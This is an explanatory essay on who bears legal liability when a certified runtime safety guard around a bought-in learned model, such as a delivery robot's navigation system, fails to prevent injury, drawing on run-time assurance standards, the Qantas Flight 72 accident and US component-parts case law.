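# Who is liable when a certified safety guard around a third-party AI model lets harm through?

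## What is a certified safety envelope, and what would it mean to shift liability?

A safety envelope is the set of states or actions that a guard permits a machine. The guard is deterministic software or hardware that checks a learned model's output while the system runs, and blocks or replaces any output that breaks its fixed rules. Engineers like to add a guard because a learned model's behaviour comes from training on data, not from written rules. The envelope is certified once a regulator or an independent body has found that the guard meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Often the firm that builds the machine has bought the model from another firm. If the machine then hurts someone, a court may have to decide which firm is liable and whether the certificate makes any difference.

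The engineering pattern is older than today's AI models. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a decision module switches control to a verified fallback whenever the system nears the edge of its safe envelope. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering work, traces the pattern's later use in flight control and spacecraft. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues explain in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that the pattern is used because machine-learning components have "long-tail faults", rare failures that make them unsuitable for safety-critical tasks on their own. A monitor that engineers can verify compensates for these faults, but its own limited performance limits what the whole machine can do.

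### A robot, a guard and a pedestrian

Take a firm that wants to sell delivery robots for city pavements. It buys a navigation model from a second firm. Several times a second the model reads the cameras and distance sensors and proposes a speed and a direction. The buyer does not entirely trust it, and adds a guard with two rules. The robot may never exceed 6 km/h, and it may never go faster than lets it stop within the clear distance that its sensors report ahead. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes bite, *a* the deceleration and *d* the clear distance, the stopping rule is:

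*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

If the delay is 0.2 seconds and the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second, the robot needs about 1.26 metres to stop from 6 km/h. If the sensors detect only one metre of clear pavement, the guard limits the speed to about 5.2 km/h, even if the model outputs a higher speed.

A testing body certifies that the guard enforces both rules, provided that the pavement is dry, the brakes work properly and the sensors are accurate. A delivery company buys forty of the robots. One of them turns across a woman's path, knocks her over and breaks her hip. The guard ran as its certificate describes. The model proposed the turn and the guard let it through, either because no rule covered such a turn or because one of the assumptions failed.

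The firm that trained the navigation model is the model provider. The firm that combined it with the guard and built the robot is the integrator, and the delivery company that runs the robots is the operator. The testing body is the certifier, and the woman is the victim. The operator also has an insurer, which has promised to pay claims up to some limit.

Most of this has a real counterpart. The delivery company Serve Robotics changed its software to slow its robots near bus shelters after crashes there, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The shelters' glass walls are hard for robots to detect. South Korea has required safety certificates for outdoor robots since the law changed in November 2023. The test has 16 items, including speed control, emergency stopping and obstacle detection, according to Asia Business Daily's *Newbility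 Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*.

The Korean certificate covers the finished robot and not a guard alone, but it shows what "under stated assumptions" means in practice. Hyundai's MobED Pro received one on 22 June 2026. *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) lists the registered limits as a top speed of 10 km/h, a speed of 5.86 km/h or less on slopes, and a maximum slope of 10 degrees. The robot may not use pedestrian crossings, because Hyundai applied for a certificate without the crossing test. Nobody has found the robot either safe or unsafe on crossings, so the certificate gives pedestrians there little assurance.

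KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman who worked as a parking attendant at Arizona State University has sued Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its food delivery robots knocked her to the ground in the autumn of 2023. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* quotes a police report on an injury to an employee at the same university, which describes a robot "abruptly changing direction". In both cases the robot carried one company's name, and the injured person knew whom to call. A cyclist in New Jersey who says a robot struck him plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company, according to Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*. His case is closer to the example here because it involves more than one company. A report that Mozilla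 commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila describes AI's "problem of many hands", in which several firms contribute to one opaque system and the injured person has to work out which of them to blame.

### The law she would use

In the United States the woman with the broken hip has two main routes, negligence and product liability.

Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. An essay in Lawfare explains that a firm owes that care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Until the early twentieth century, an injured person could generally sue only the firm that had sold them the product. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how *MacPherson v. Buick*, a case about a defective car, ended that limit and let a driver or even a pedestrian sue a manufacturer they had never dealt with. The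 integrator might be negligent if it never tested its robots in a crowd. The provider might be negligent if its engineers had seen the model swerve near people and shipped it anyway.

Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* illustrates strict liability with a neighbour's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, however good the fence was. The fence resembles a guard around a model, but product liability is narrower than the dog rule because a maker or seller pays only if the product had a defect. If it did, the seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care", according to the American Law Institute's 1965 summary, which most states adopted.

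The Institute's later summary, from 1998, divides defects into three kinds, and CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, sets out the text:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own intended design. One robot left the factory with a badly fitted brake and needs two metres to stop.
- A design defect is a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, where leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe. The guard looks only straight ahead, and a cheap side sensor would have caught the woman.
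- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction. Nobody told the operator to keep the robots off wet pavement.

Courts have widely adopted the three categories, but they have been less willing to require victims to identify a specific alternative design. Sharkey reports that most courts instead weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is much like asking whether the maker took reasonable care. A complaint that the guard had the wrong rules is a complaint about design, so "strict" liability may be less strict in such a case than the term suggests.

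Liability may also depend on what counts as a product. A robot is a physical thing that a firm makes and sells, so the integrator can hardly deny that it is one. The navigation model is software. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The woman may therefore be able to sue the integrator in both product liability and negligence, but have only negligence as a safe route against the provider, before anyone examines what either of them did.

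On either route she has to prove that the carelessness or the defect caused her injury. A Texas case in the same CALI chapter shows how hard this can be even with ordinary machinery. Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup hit two parked cars, and its rear axle assembly came apart. Ledesma argued that a defect had broken the assembly and caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash had broken the assembly. The jury believed Ledesma and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial because the jurors had not been required to decide whether the truck departed from its design. In Texas, a claimant has to identify a specific defect and rule out other possible causes, because a failure alone proves little. With the robot, the model's proposal and the guard's approval both led to the injury, and the logs that could separate their effects are probably on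 a defendant's servers.

The path to harm can be even longer. In Tallinn in October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked hard, and up to nine people were hurt as standing passengers fell (Daily Baltic, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, 2026). A passenger who sued the robot's maker would have to trace the fall through the driver's braking back to the robot.

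When an injury has more than one legal cause, several firms may be liable for it together. Suppose a court puts the woman's loss at $300,000 and finds the integrator two-thirds responsible and the provider one-third. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $300,000 from either of them. If she collects from the integrator, it has recourse against the provider, meaning it can claim back $100,000. If the provider has gone bankrupt by then, the integrator bears that loss instead of the woman, as the rule intends. Many states have limited the rule, so that in some or all cases a defendant pays only its own share.

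An indemnity is a contractual promise to bear another party's loss. When the integrator bought the provider's model, it may have agreed to cover any claim over injuries. If so, the $100,000 stays with the integrator. The woman never signed that contract, so it does not limit whom she can sue.

Preemption is the displacement of state-law claims by federal law. It exists only in federal systems like the American one, where most injury law is state law. If Congress or a federal agency has settled how safe a product must be, a court may refuse to let a jury apply a different standard under state law. This matters for aircraft and medical devices, which federal agencies approve. A pavement robot that runs under a state statute is different because a state cannot preempt its own law in this sense, although its legislature can change that law.

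### Three meanings of "shift"

People who say that a certificate "shifts liability" from the provider to the integrator could mean that the victim can no longer sue the provider. They could also mean that the victim can still sue either firm, but the integrator bears the loss in the end. Or they could mean that the integrator must now satisfy the regulator, which need not involve the victim.

Existing rules show the regulator's side most clearly. Virginia limits delivery robots to 10 miles per hour on sidewalks and crosswalks and requires brakes that can bring them to a controlled stop. The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* also requires the operator to display its identity on the robot and carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. That minimum covers all the robots under the operator's control combined, so a single broken hip could use it up. This section of the code puts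 no duty on the firm that trained the navigation model. Florida requires the same amount of insurance and allows a robot on a sidewalk only while its operator is actively controlling or monitoring it, according to the Florida Senate's published text.

In Korea, Hyundai obtained the certificate for its MobED Pro, but robot operators must carry the insurance, as Daum's *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks* notes. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2025) table of contents for the robot statute lists an article on revoking a certificate right after the one on granting it. Revocation would seriously hurt a manufacturer, but it would not cover an injured person's medical bills.

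In a Virginia version of the example, the woman sues only the integrator, because it built the robot and has money, and she wins her $300,000. The provider had agreed in the model's purchase contract to indemnify the integrator for injuries that the model's steering causes, so it repays the integrator. The state directs its questions about insurance to the operator, even though the woman didn't sue it.

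If the integrator agrees by contract to cover the provider's losses, the final payer changes, but the lawsuit and the operator's duties stay the same. A statute barring claims against model providers would leave the woman with one fewer defendant, though the integrator might still recover money from the provider under their contract. A certificate affects dealings with the regulator, since some firm had to apply for it and can lose it. Whether it also affects whom the woman can sue or who finally pays depends on how much weight courts give it and on what the firms wrote into their contracts.

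### Why both firms look responsible

The case for holding the integrator liable starts with the fact that it chose this model over others, wrote the two rules, decided where the sensors would point and told the certifier what to assume. The provider may never have examined the pavements in the city where the woman fell.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give this view some technical support in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They describe the promise of the architecture as "separation", meaning that the safety argument should depend on the gate and not on the model behind it, so that a firm can retrain or replace the model without repeating the argument. They prove a version of this for systems where the model can reach the motors only through the gate, and where the gate and its fallback meet their stated error limits. In such systems, the probability of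 breaking the safety specification stays under a fixed bound, which is the same for every model, including one built to cause trouble. The model affects only how well the machine does its job and how often the fallback takes over.

It seems odd to blame a model's maker if safety does not depend on which model is inside the envelope. However, the theorem covers only whether the system meets a written specification, not whether it prevents injuries such as broken hips. It also leaves a small probability of failure and does not determine who should pay when a failure occurs.

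The case against the provider is simpler. Its model proposed the turn, while the guard only failed to stop it. Sharkey argues that developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other firms build) may be liable for a defective component even if they disclaim responsibility for what others make of it, and cites the California Supreme Court's view that a component maker may be in the best position to ensure a product's safety. The guard's presence can also count against the provider, as a sign that the model was unsafe around pedestrians without one. It can equally count against the integrator, which evidently knew the model needed a guard.

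Sharkey would have courts look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could most readily have prevented the harm. In the robot case, that could be either the provider or the integrator. The provider could retrain the model once and make every robot that uses it less prone to sudden turns. The integrator could add a third rule to its guard, limiting how sharply the robot may turn when someone is beside it. That rule would protect only the people near the integrator's own robots, but it might take an engineer just an afternoon to add.

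## How can harm get past a guard that works as certified?

A guard can have other gaps besides the missing rule about sharp turns, and who is responsible for a gap depends on how the guard works. Aviation engineers have described this in the most detail. They use the term run-time assurance for designs like Simplex that check a component while it runs. The main standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269-21. ASTM International, a private standards organisation, wrote it with drones in mind, but the same design fits a delivery robot.

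### From the model's proposal to the motors

The standard's term for the learned model is "complex function", which covers any component that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks. The model proposes a command. An input manager screens the sensor data and drops values that are out of range or contradict other readings. A safety monitor then compares the proposed command, or the machine's actual movement, with a trigger threshold. While the command or movement stays within the threshold, a switch passes the model's command to the motors. If the threshold is crossed, the monitor sets the switch to a recovery function, a simpler program designed to keep the machine safe. For the robot, recovery could mean braking in a straight line. The monitor may return control to the model once the danger has passed.

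The threshold lies inside the edge of the safety envelope because the recovery function needs room to act. If the robot must never touch a person, the threshold must be at least one stopping distance before contact. ASTM lists four possible outcomes. In the worst, the monitor detects the problem and switches to the recovery function, but the recovery function cannot keep the machine inside the envelope, and the system fails.

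To find out where that could happen, the designer works out the system's coverage. Let *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on be the sets of situations in which each monitor can detect trouble, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on the sets from which each recovery function can keep the machine safe. Then:

coverage = (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …)

A guard covers a hazard only if at least one monitor can detect it and at least one recovery function can handle it. On ice, the robot might detect a child but be unable to stop, so ice is outside the coverage. In the paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, say the designer can either add a monitor or recovery function that closes such a gap or forbid the machine to operate there.

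The "designer" is whoever is responsible for designing, developing or integrating the guarded system, which for the delivery robot is the integrator. The standard's mandatory duties fall on the designer, including the duty to make sure that the system runs only within its coverage. A firm that only supplied the model has none of these duties.

The standard's first worked example, which contains no AI, is a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The untrusted component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learned controller that flew on an experimental aircraft. Its neural network learned how the real aircraft differed from the designers' model of it, and a human safety pilot served as the recovery function. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From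 a Dependability Perspective* that some self-driving cars have a simple collision detector that triggers emergency braking.

### Why engineers examine the guard more closely than the model

The small program is certified instead of the large one that does the driving, mostly because testing the large one enough to show it is safe would take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby put the target for commercial aircraft at about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Demonstrating the target by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running continuously, it would take more than a century.

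Engineers can examine how ordinary software, or a guard with two rules, works and show why it should not fail. They cannot yet do this for a learned model, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training.

The guard then has to provide the assurance that the model cannot, and Nagarajan and colleagues explain that its parts must meet the level the model's job would have required. If a fault in the steering could bring down an aircraft, the guard around a learned steering program has to meet the level for steering. In return, the integrator can buy a model without its source code or engineering records. The standard also aims to let the integrator upgrade the model after the first certification with little further approval work, so a certificate could remain in force after the model the certifier examined has been replaced.

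Engineers disagree about how much they may overlook in a model once it has a guard. ASTM recommends against using a guard to make up for a poorly designed model, but it words this as a "should", which it treats as advice, rather than a "shall", which is mandatory. Brat and Pai (2023) are stricter. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations published by NASA, they say that adding a guard removes none of the assurance duties on the component behind it. Somebody has to examine the model to know whether it is poorly designed. A better model also gives a second layer of protection if the guard and the rest of the machine interact unexpectedly.

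Brat and Pai's argument seems stronger. Suppose a guard misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, at random. If the model makes 100 unsafe proposals a day, one gets through about every 100 days, but if it makes one a month, one gets through about every 800 years. Wan and colleagues proved a fixed upper bound that holds for any model, and a good model can stay far below it.

A certificate for this kind of guard confirms that the guard detects and recovers from certain kinds of misbehaviour within a stated coverage. It may confirm nothing about the model, and it does not confirm that the customer's building or street is within that coverage.

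### The same guard on a wet floor

Suppose the integrator also sells a faster robot, for warehouses, that travels at 3 metres per second, or about 11 km/h. It uses the same stopping rule. The brakes take half a second to bite and then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance in metres is:

3 × 0.5 + 3²/(2 × 2) = 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75

The guard brakes when something is 3.75 metres ahead, and on a dry floor the robot stops with nothing to spare. Then somebody mops the floor, and the braking falls to 1 metre per second every second. The robot now needs 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 metres, but the guard still triggers at 3.75. The robot covers 1.5 metres before the brakes bite and has 2.25 metres left. Its speed when it reaches the obstacle, in metres per second, is:

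√(3² − 2 × 1 × 2.25) = √4.5 ≈ 2.1

That is about 70% of its original speed. Other small departures from what the guard assumes do similar damage:

| What is different | Distance the robot needs | Its speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor halves the braking | 6 m | 2.1 m/s |
| Brakes take 1 second to bite instead of 0.5 | 5.25 m | 2.4 m/s |
| Sensors overstate the clear distance by 1 metre | 3.75 m, but it has 2.75 m | 2.0 m/s |
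| The person ahead is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s | 5.75 m | 2.0 m/s |

The guard's code runs exactly as written in every row. An extra half-second of delay is worse than the wet floor, which helps explain why ASTM requires the designer to quantify every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

The integrator could have assumed the floor was always wet. The guard would then trigger at 6 metres, and with only 3.75 metres clear ahead it would hold the robot to about 2.3 metres per second, even on a dry floor. The customer's robot would be noticeably slower in narrow aisles. The integrator had to choose between speed and margin, and chose speed with the certifier's agreement.

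### Five ways through

Harm can get past a guard because the specification omits a hazard. The stopping rule treats whatever is ahead as standing still, so it doesn't cover the walking person in the table. The integrator wrote the specification and normally decided what to leave out, but the certifier accepted the list of hazards, and the model provider may have known of a flaw in the model's behavior and not disclosed it. Some omissions are more excusable than others. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included the San Francisco crash in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which dragged them for several yards. But they also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. An integrator that relied on such a system as its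 only guard could hardly claim that a crash at an intersection was unforeseeable.

The specification may also be complete but rest on a false assumption or a false sensor reading, as in the wet floor example. If the manual restricted the robot to dry floors, the operator ignored a condition of its safe use. If the manual didn't mention floor conditions, the mistake looks more like the integrator's. Brat and Pai recommend checking that the conditions assumed in design match those of actual use, but a certifier that examines the guard in a laboratory may never see the warehouse where it is used.

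Liability for sensing errors is harder to assign, because the guard and the model may rely on the same faulty perception of their surroundings. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can check its position with an ordinary navigation system, but a car has to recognise people, usually with another learned model. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby note that its sensors had detected her for more than five seconds before the crash, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software could have applied a perfect braking rule and still failed to prevent the crash. The integrator would have made the decision to share that software, but the provider or a sensor maker might have made the errors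 in it.

A coding error in the guard is a simpler case. If a programmer leaves out the delay term, the warehouse robot brakes 2.25 metres from the obstacle instead of 3.75, and hits it at about 2.4 metres per second on a dry floor. Strictly, this guard does not work as certified, even if it has a valid certificate. The error traces to the firm that programmed the guard, and then to the certifier that missed it. Certification should be best at catching this kind of error, since Brat and Pai want engineers to be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and back.

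Sometimes the recovery action causes the harm. If a robot carrying a tall load brakes hard, the load can fall on a worker. The model may not have caused the problem, because a false alarm can trigger the recovery even when the model's proposal was good. Responsibility starts with whoever designed the recovery, normally the integrator. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic system forced the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Federal prosecutors charged Boeing with misleading regulators about the flight-control system, according to Fortune's *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old* (2026). A judge approved the dismissal of the case in November 2025 under an agreement that required Boeing to spend another $1 billion on fines, compensation and safety. A certificate is less reliable if the applicant misled the certifier about the system.

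Finally, someone may loosen the guard or switch it off. A guard that keeps stopping the robot for no reason costs its operator money, and an updated model may reach the threshold more often than the old one did. Suppose the operator's technician changes the guard's braking setting from 2 metres per second every second to 3, although the brakes themselves haven't changed. The trigger point moves from 3.75 metres to 3, the robot stops less often, and on a dry floor it now hits an obstacle at 1.7 metres per second. The operator made that change, but the integrator had decided who could adjust the setting. To reduce the temptation, ASTM recommends that the designer set the threshold with an acceptable rate of false alarms in mind.

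An injured person would need records to tell these five failures apart. Brat and Pai recommend that the system keep the monitor's data for analysis after an incident. Without that data, it could be hard to show even that the guard had intervened. Whether any of these failures is a legal defect is a separate question.

### Qantas Flight 72

Several of these failures combined in one accident, which involved equipment from two firms but no learned model. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Three units made by Northrop Grumman measured the plane's angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), among other things. Flight control computers made by Airbus used these measurements and were designed to push the nose down if the angle became too high.

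After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explained in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the computers had a fixed filter against bad data. The computers normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2, but if either angle differed greatly from those of the other two units, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. That afternoon, unit 1 began sending short bursts of false values marked as valid. The filter could handle a single spike but not a second one present 1.2 seconds after the first began, so the computers accepted a false angle as real.

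The flight computers pushed the aircraft's nose down to correct a nonexistent danger. The command lasted less than two seconds and threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The protective action caused the harm because the sensor data were false and the filter was not designed to handle that pattern of spikes. The flaw lay in the algorithm Airbus had designed, so it was not a coding error in the narrow sense.

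Each firm could cite a standard that its product had met. Northrop Grumman's units had failed in this way three times in 128 million hours of operation, which satisfied Airbus's reliability specification. Airbus's filter had caused one such dive in 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB found that this was within the probability that the certification rules allowed for an effect of that severity.

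Some facts also count against both Airbus and Northrop Grumman. Airbus's reviews, safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s did not reveal the flaw. Northrop Grumman's safety analysis did not identify this kind of failure, and the unit's self-tests were not designed to catch it. The same unit on the same aircraft had produced similar spikes in September 2006. After the accident, Airbus redesigned the filter, and Northrop Grumman improved the self-tests at Airbus's request. None of this is a legal finding, since it is not the ATSB's job to apportion blame or determine liability.

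The injured people could claim against both makers. By December 2011 almost 150 passengers had received up to $400,000 each, and 16 others were preparing to sue Airbus and Northrop Grumman, according to AVweb's *Airline, Manufacturers Still Paying For 2008 Incident*. Qantas paid the compensation, according to International Business Times' *Qantas Compensates 144 Passengers of Perth-Bound Flight with $400,000 each*, although the airline blamed faulty software and denied fault. The NZ Herald reported in 2014 that the two makers had chosen not to contest liability and that many of the people on board had settled.

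Two flight attendants from New Zealand did worse when they sued both makers in Illinois, alleging defects in design and product (Midpage, *Tuna v. Airbus*, 2017). The makers argued that New Zealand law applied. That country pays accident victims through a public no-fault scheme and bars them from claiming compensatory damages. The Illinois courts agreed with the makers, according to an Illinois State Bar Association case summary, and the state's supreme court refused to hear a further appeal in November 2017 (Counsel Stack, *Fuzzy Tuna v. Airbus, S.A.S*, 2017). The attendants lost because of where they came from, and the aircraft's certification did not affect the outcome.

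The captain and two other crew members settled with both makers in July 2018, days before a hearing in Chicago. The terms are confidential, according to Mad About Planes' *Qantas crew settles lawsuit decade after computer sent plane into dives* (2018). Since neither maker had contested liability, the Illinois courts did not have to decide whether Northrop Grumman's unit or Airbus's filter was more to blame.

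## Does the supplier of a part answer for the finished machine?

American courts have often had to decide whether the maker of a part or the maker of the system around it is liable, mostly in cases involving factory presses, trucks and asbestos. They usually hold that the supplier of a sound part is not liable for a defective machine that somebody else built with it. Lawyers call this the component-parts doctrine. Its standard wording is section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law. A Restatement is not a statute, but courts can adopt its wording as law.

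Under section 5, the supplier of a part is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- The part is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Institute explains the rule in official comment a. If suppliers of sound parts were liable for every machine built with them, they would have to check designs they had no role in and learn enough about each customer's business to second-guess it. A federal appeals court made the same point about a firm that had sold a replacement chain for a machine that cleans pig intestines. The court wrote that if such firms were liable, they would have to hire machine-design experts to inspect other companies' machinery.

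Under comment e, a supplier substantially participates if the buyer invites it to design a part specifically for the product, or to help change the product so that the part will fit. It may also do so by playing a large role in deciding which part to use. A supplier that merely builds a part to the buyer's specification does not substantially participate, and giving technical advice about the part is not enough by itself.

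### The press with its light curtain off

The leading example involving a safety guard is the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). McArthur Davis worked at Sharp's microwave oven factory in Memphis, on a production line with six Komatsu presses. A second supplier, Orii, had drawn the line's layout to Sharp's specifications and supplied the master controls.

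Each press came with a light curtain, an infrared beam across its front that shut the line down when something interrupted the beam. On the last press, the layout put a robot that unloaded finished parts in the beam's path. The line could not run with that curtain on, so Sharp turned it off. A metal guard stood there instead, but a person could reach around it.

On 22 September 1996, Davis noticed that the parts were coming out misshapen. He stopped the line and told a technician, who removed a scrap of metal from the press and walked back to the master control panel. Davis thought the man had gone to the quality office. He reached between the posts of the dead light curtain to pick out another scrap, and the technician restarted the line. An alarm sounded, but Davis said he did not hear it. He lost half his thumb and his first three fingers in the press.

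Davis sued Komatsu and Orii. Workers' compensation law generally stops an employee from suing the employer, which is one reason suppliers are sued so often. Orii settled, and a federal trial judge then ruled for Komatsu without a trial because the press was sound when it left the factory. Even Davis's expert criticised the line and not the press. The federal appeals court could not tell whether Tennessee recognised the component-parts doctrine, so it asked the state's highest court.

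The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 together with comment e, after finding that every court to face the question had accepted the doctrine. No Tennessee statute mentioned participation, so the court reasoned from a statute that frees a manufacturer from liability when someone later alters a safe product in a way the manufacturer could not foresee. A supplier that helps fit its part into a machine can foresee the alteration. The court contrasted this with an older case in which bleachers collapsed under a spectator. The lumber supplier escaped strict liability because it did not know what the wood was for and had not recommended the inferior grade that the builder used.

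Both sides urged the judges to decide whether Komatsu should win, but the judges refused because the federal court had not asked them that. The case returned to the Sixth Circuit, which reversed the ruling for Komatsu in *Davis v. Komatsu American Industries Corp* (2001). The evidence of participation was modest. Komatsu had wired its presses to accept commands from Orii's controls, and a Komatsu technician testified that the two firms had discussed the connection before installation. The Sixth Circuit held that a jury could find this to be substantial participation.

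They also quoted comment f, under which a supplier's participation in the integration does not matter unless the integration made the product defective. A jury could find that it had, because joining the press to the unloader had disabled the light curtain. Davis testified that his training had taught him the press would not start while he was working within the curtain. The ruling did not make Komatsu liable, but it let Davis put his case to a jury, and a trial is expensive even for a supplier whose press was sound.

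These cases seem to depend heavily on when the system became unsafe. In the New York Appellate Division's *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006), an automated loading system at a General Motors plant struck a worker in the head and pinned him. The system originally stood behind a fence with interlocked gates that kept people out while it was running, but General Motors later installed a sliding gate without an interlock. The court dismissed the claims against two suppliers because their parts were sound. It also dismissed the claims against the firm that had designed the whole system, because the system had been safe until General Motors changed it. In the Memphis case, by contrast, the layout had required Sharp to disable the guard from the start.

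### Who should have fitted the guard?

Section 5 is harder to apply when the part itself works well and the dispute is over which firm should have added a missing guard. The best-known test comes from the Third Circuit's *Verge v. Ford Motor Co* (1978). A garbage truck with no backup buzzer reversed without warning on St. Croix and broke the leg of Jesus Garcia Verge, a member of its crew. Ford had made the cab and chassis, and another company, Leach, had shortened the chassis and mounted the compactor. Leach settled before trial, and a jury awarded Verge $75,000 against Ford.

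The appeals court threw out the award. When several firms build a product in stages, it held, a court should decide who was responsible for a missing safety device by looking mainly at three factors:

- Trade custom is the stage at which firms generally install the device.
- Relative expertise is which firm best understands the design problem and the safety techniques.
- Practicality is the stage at which installing the device is most feasible.

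The evidence on custom was too limited to use. On expertise, Leach had been in the garbage-truck business since 1932. On practicality, the same Ford chassis could become a flatbed, which has a clear rear view and needs no buzzer, and nobody had shown that Ford could tell which chassis would become garbage trucks. Leach was much better placed to deal with that use, although the judges did not suggest that Ford could not foresee it.

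A press maker had made a similar argument six years earlier and lost in the New Jersey Supreme Court, in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972). John Bexiga, 18, was feeding metal discs by hand into a foot-operated punch press. He had run about 270 cycles in 40 minutes when he reached back to straighten a disc just as his foot pressed the pedal. The press had no guard to keep his hand out. The lower courts thought the manufacturer was not liable because buyers customarily fitted their own guards and a state statute required factory owners to do so.

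The New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed. An expert had testified that buyers almost never fitted the guards, and the judges would not leave safety to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". They accepted that the manufacturer could not supply a guard for every job the press might do, but a pair of buttons, spaced so that the operator needs both hands to start the press, would suit any normal job. If the manufacturer could feasibly fit such a device, it was not excused by expecting someone else to do so. It also could not blame Bexiga for putting his hand under the ram, because the device should have prevented that accident. The court ordered a new trial.

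The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The judges in *Verge* distinguished *Bexiga* on practicality, because no single device suited every use of the chassis, as one had for the press. The real difference is over custom. If everyone in an industry leaves the guard to the buyer, that industry has a good argument under *Verge*, but under *Bexiga* the custom may be part of the problem.

A similar conflict arose in the Third Circuit's *D'Angelo v. ADS Machinery Corporation* (2005), which does not cite *Bexiga*. A machine made by ADS crushed Leonard D'Angelo's hand at a Pennsylvania steel plant. The machine was one of about 60 components in a 600-yard galvanizing line. D'Angelo's expert said it needed a locked gate that would open only after the moving parts had stopped. Under the sales contract, ADS supplied certain guards that attached to the machine, while the plant's owner and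 a contractor handled guards that stood on the foundations. But under a Pennsylvania rule similar to New Jersey's, a manufacturer could not delegate its duty to provide a safe product.

The judges let the jury see the contract anyway. It was evidence on the *Verge* factors, and the trial judge had told the jurors to consider who was responsible only if they first found that the machine was a component rather than a finished product. The jury found no defect in the machine, and the verdict stood. The decision is not binding precedent, but it suggests that a supplier's freedom to leave the guard to others may depend on whether a jury sees its product as a component or a finished product.

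Indiana has a more exact rule, from the Indiana Supreme Court's *Brewer v. PACCAR, Inc.* (2019). PACCAR sold a "glider kit", the body and frame of a semi-truck to which the buyer adds an engine, transmission and exhaust. The kit had a forty-foot blind spot behind it and no backup alarm or camera. A truck built from the kit reversed into Rickey Brewer, a construction foreman, and killed him. Unlike Ford's chassis, the kit had only one foreseeable use. The court held that the maker of such a part escapes the duty to fit safety features, as a matter of law, only if it offered them to the final manufacturer, which declined them, or if the finished product can be used safely without them. PACCAR said the features were optional extras. The buyer denied receiving a list of options, and PACCAR had produced no invoice or purchase order to refute that, so the court left the question to a jury.

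The Indiana rule is more lenient toward suppliers of parts that can be used in many different configurations. A supplier has no duty to add safety features when the final manufacturer chooses the configuration and there are too many possibilities for the supplier to know which features are needed or how to include them.

The law professor David Fischer (2002) thinks the *Verge* factors work better than the participation rule. In *Product Liability*, he gives the example of a Rhode Island firm that chose the parts for a conveyor belt and then faced a jury over a missing shield. The firm said that only the contractor, working on site, could make the shield. If so, the firm had participated in the design but had no practical way to fix the fault. Fischer argues that the *Verge* factors usually point to the cheapest cost avoider. But they are less predictable, and a supplier that wants to know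 its position before it signs a contract may prefer a rule about its own conduct.

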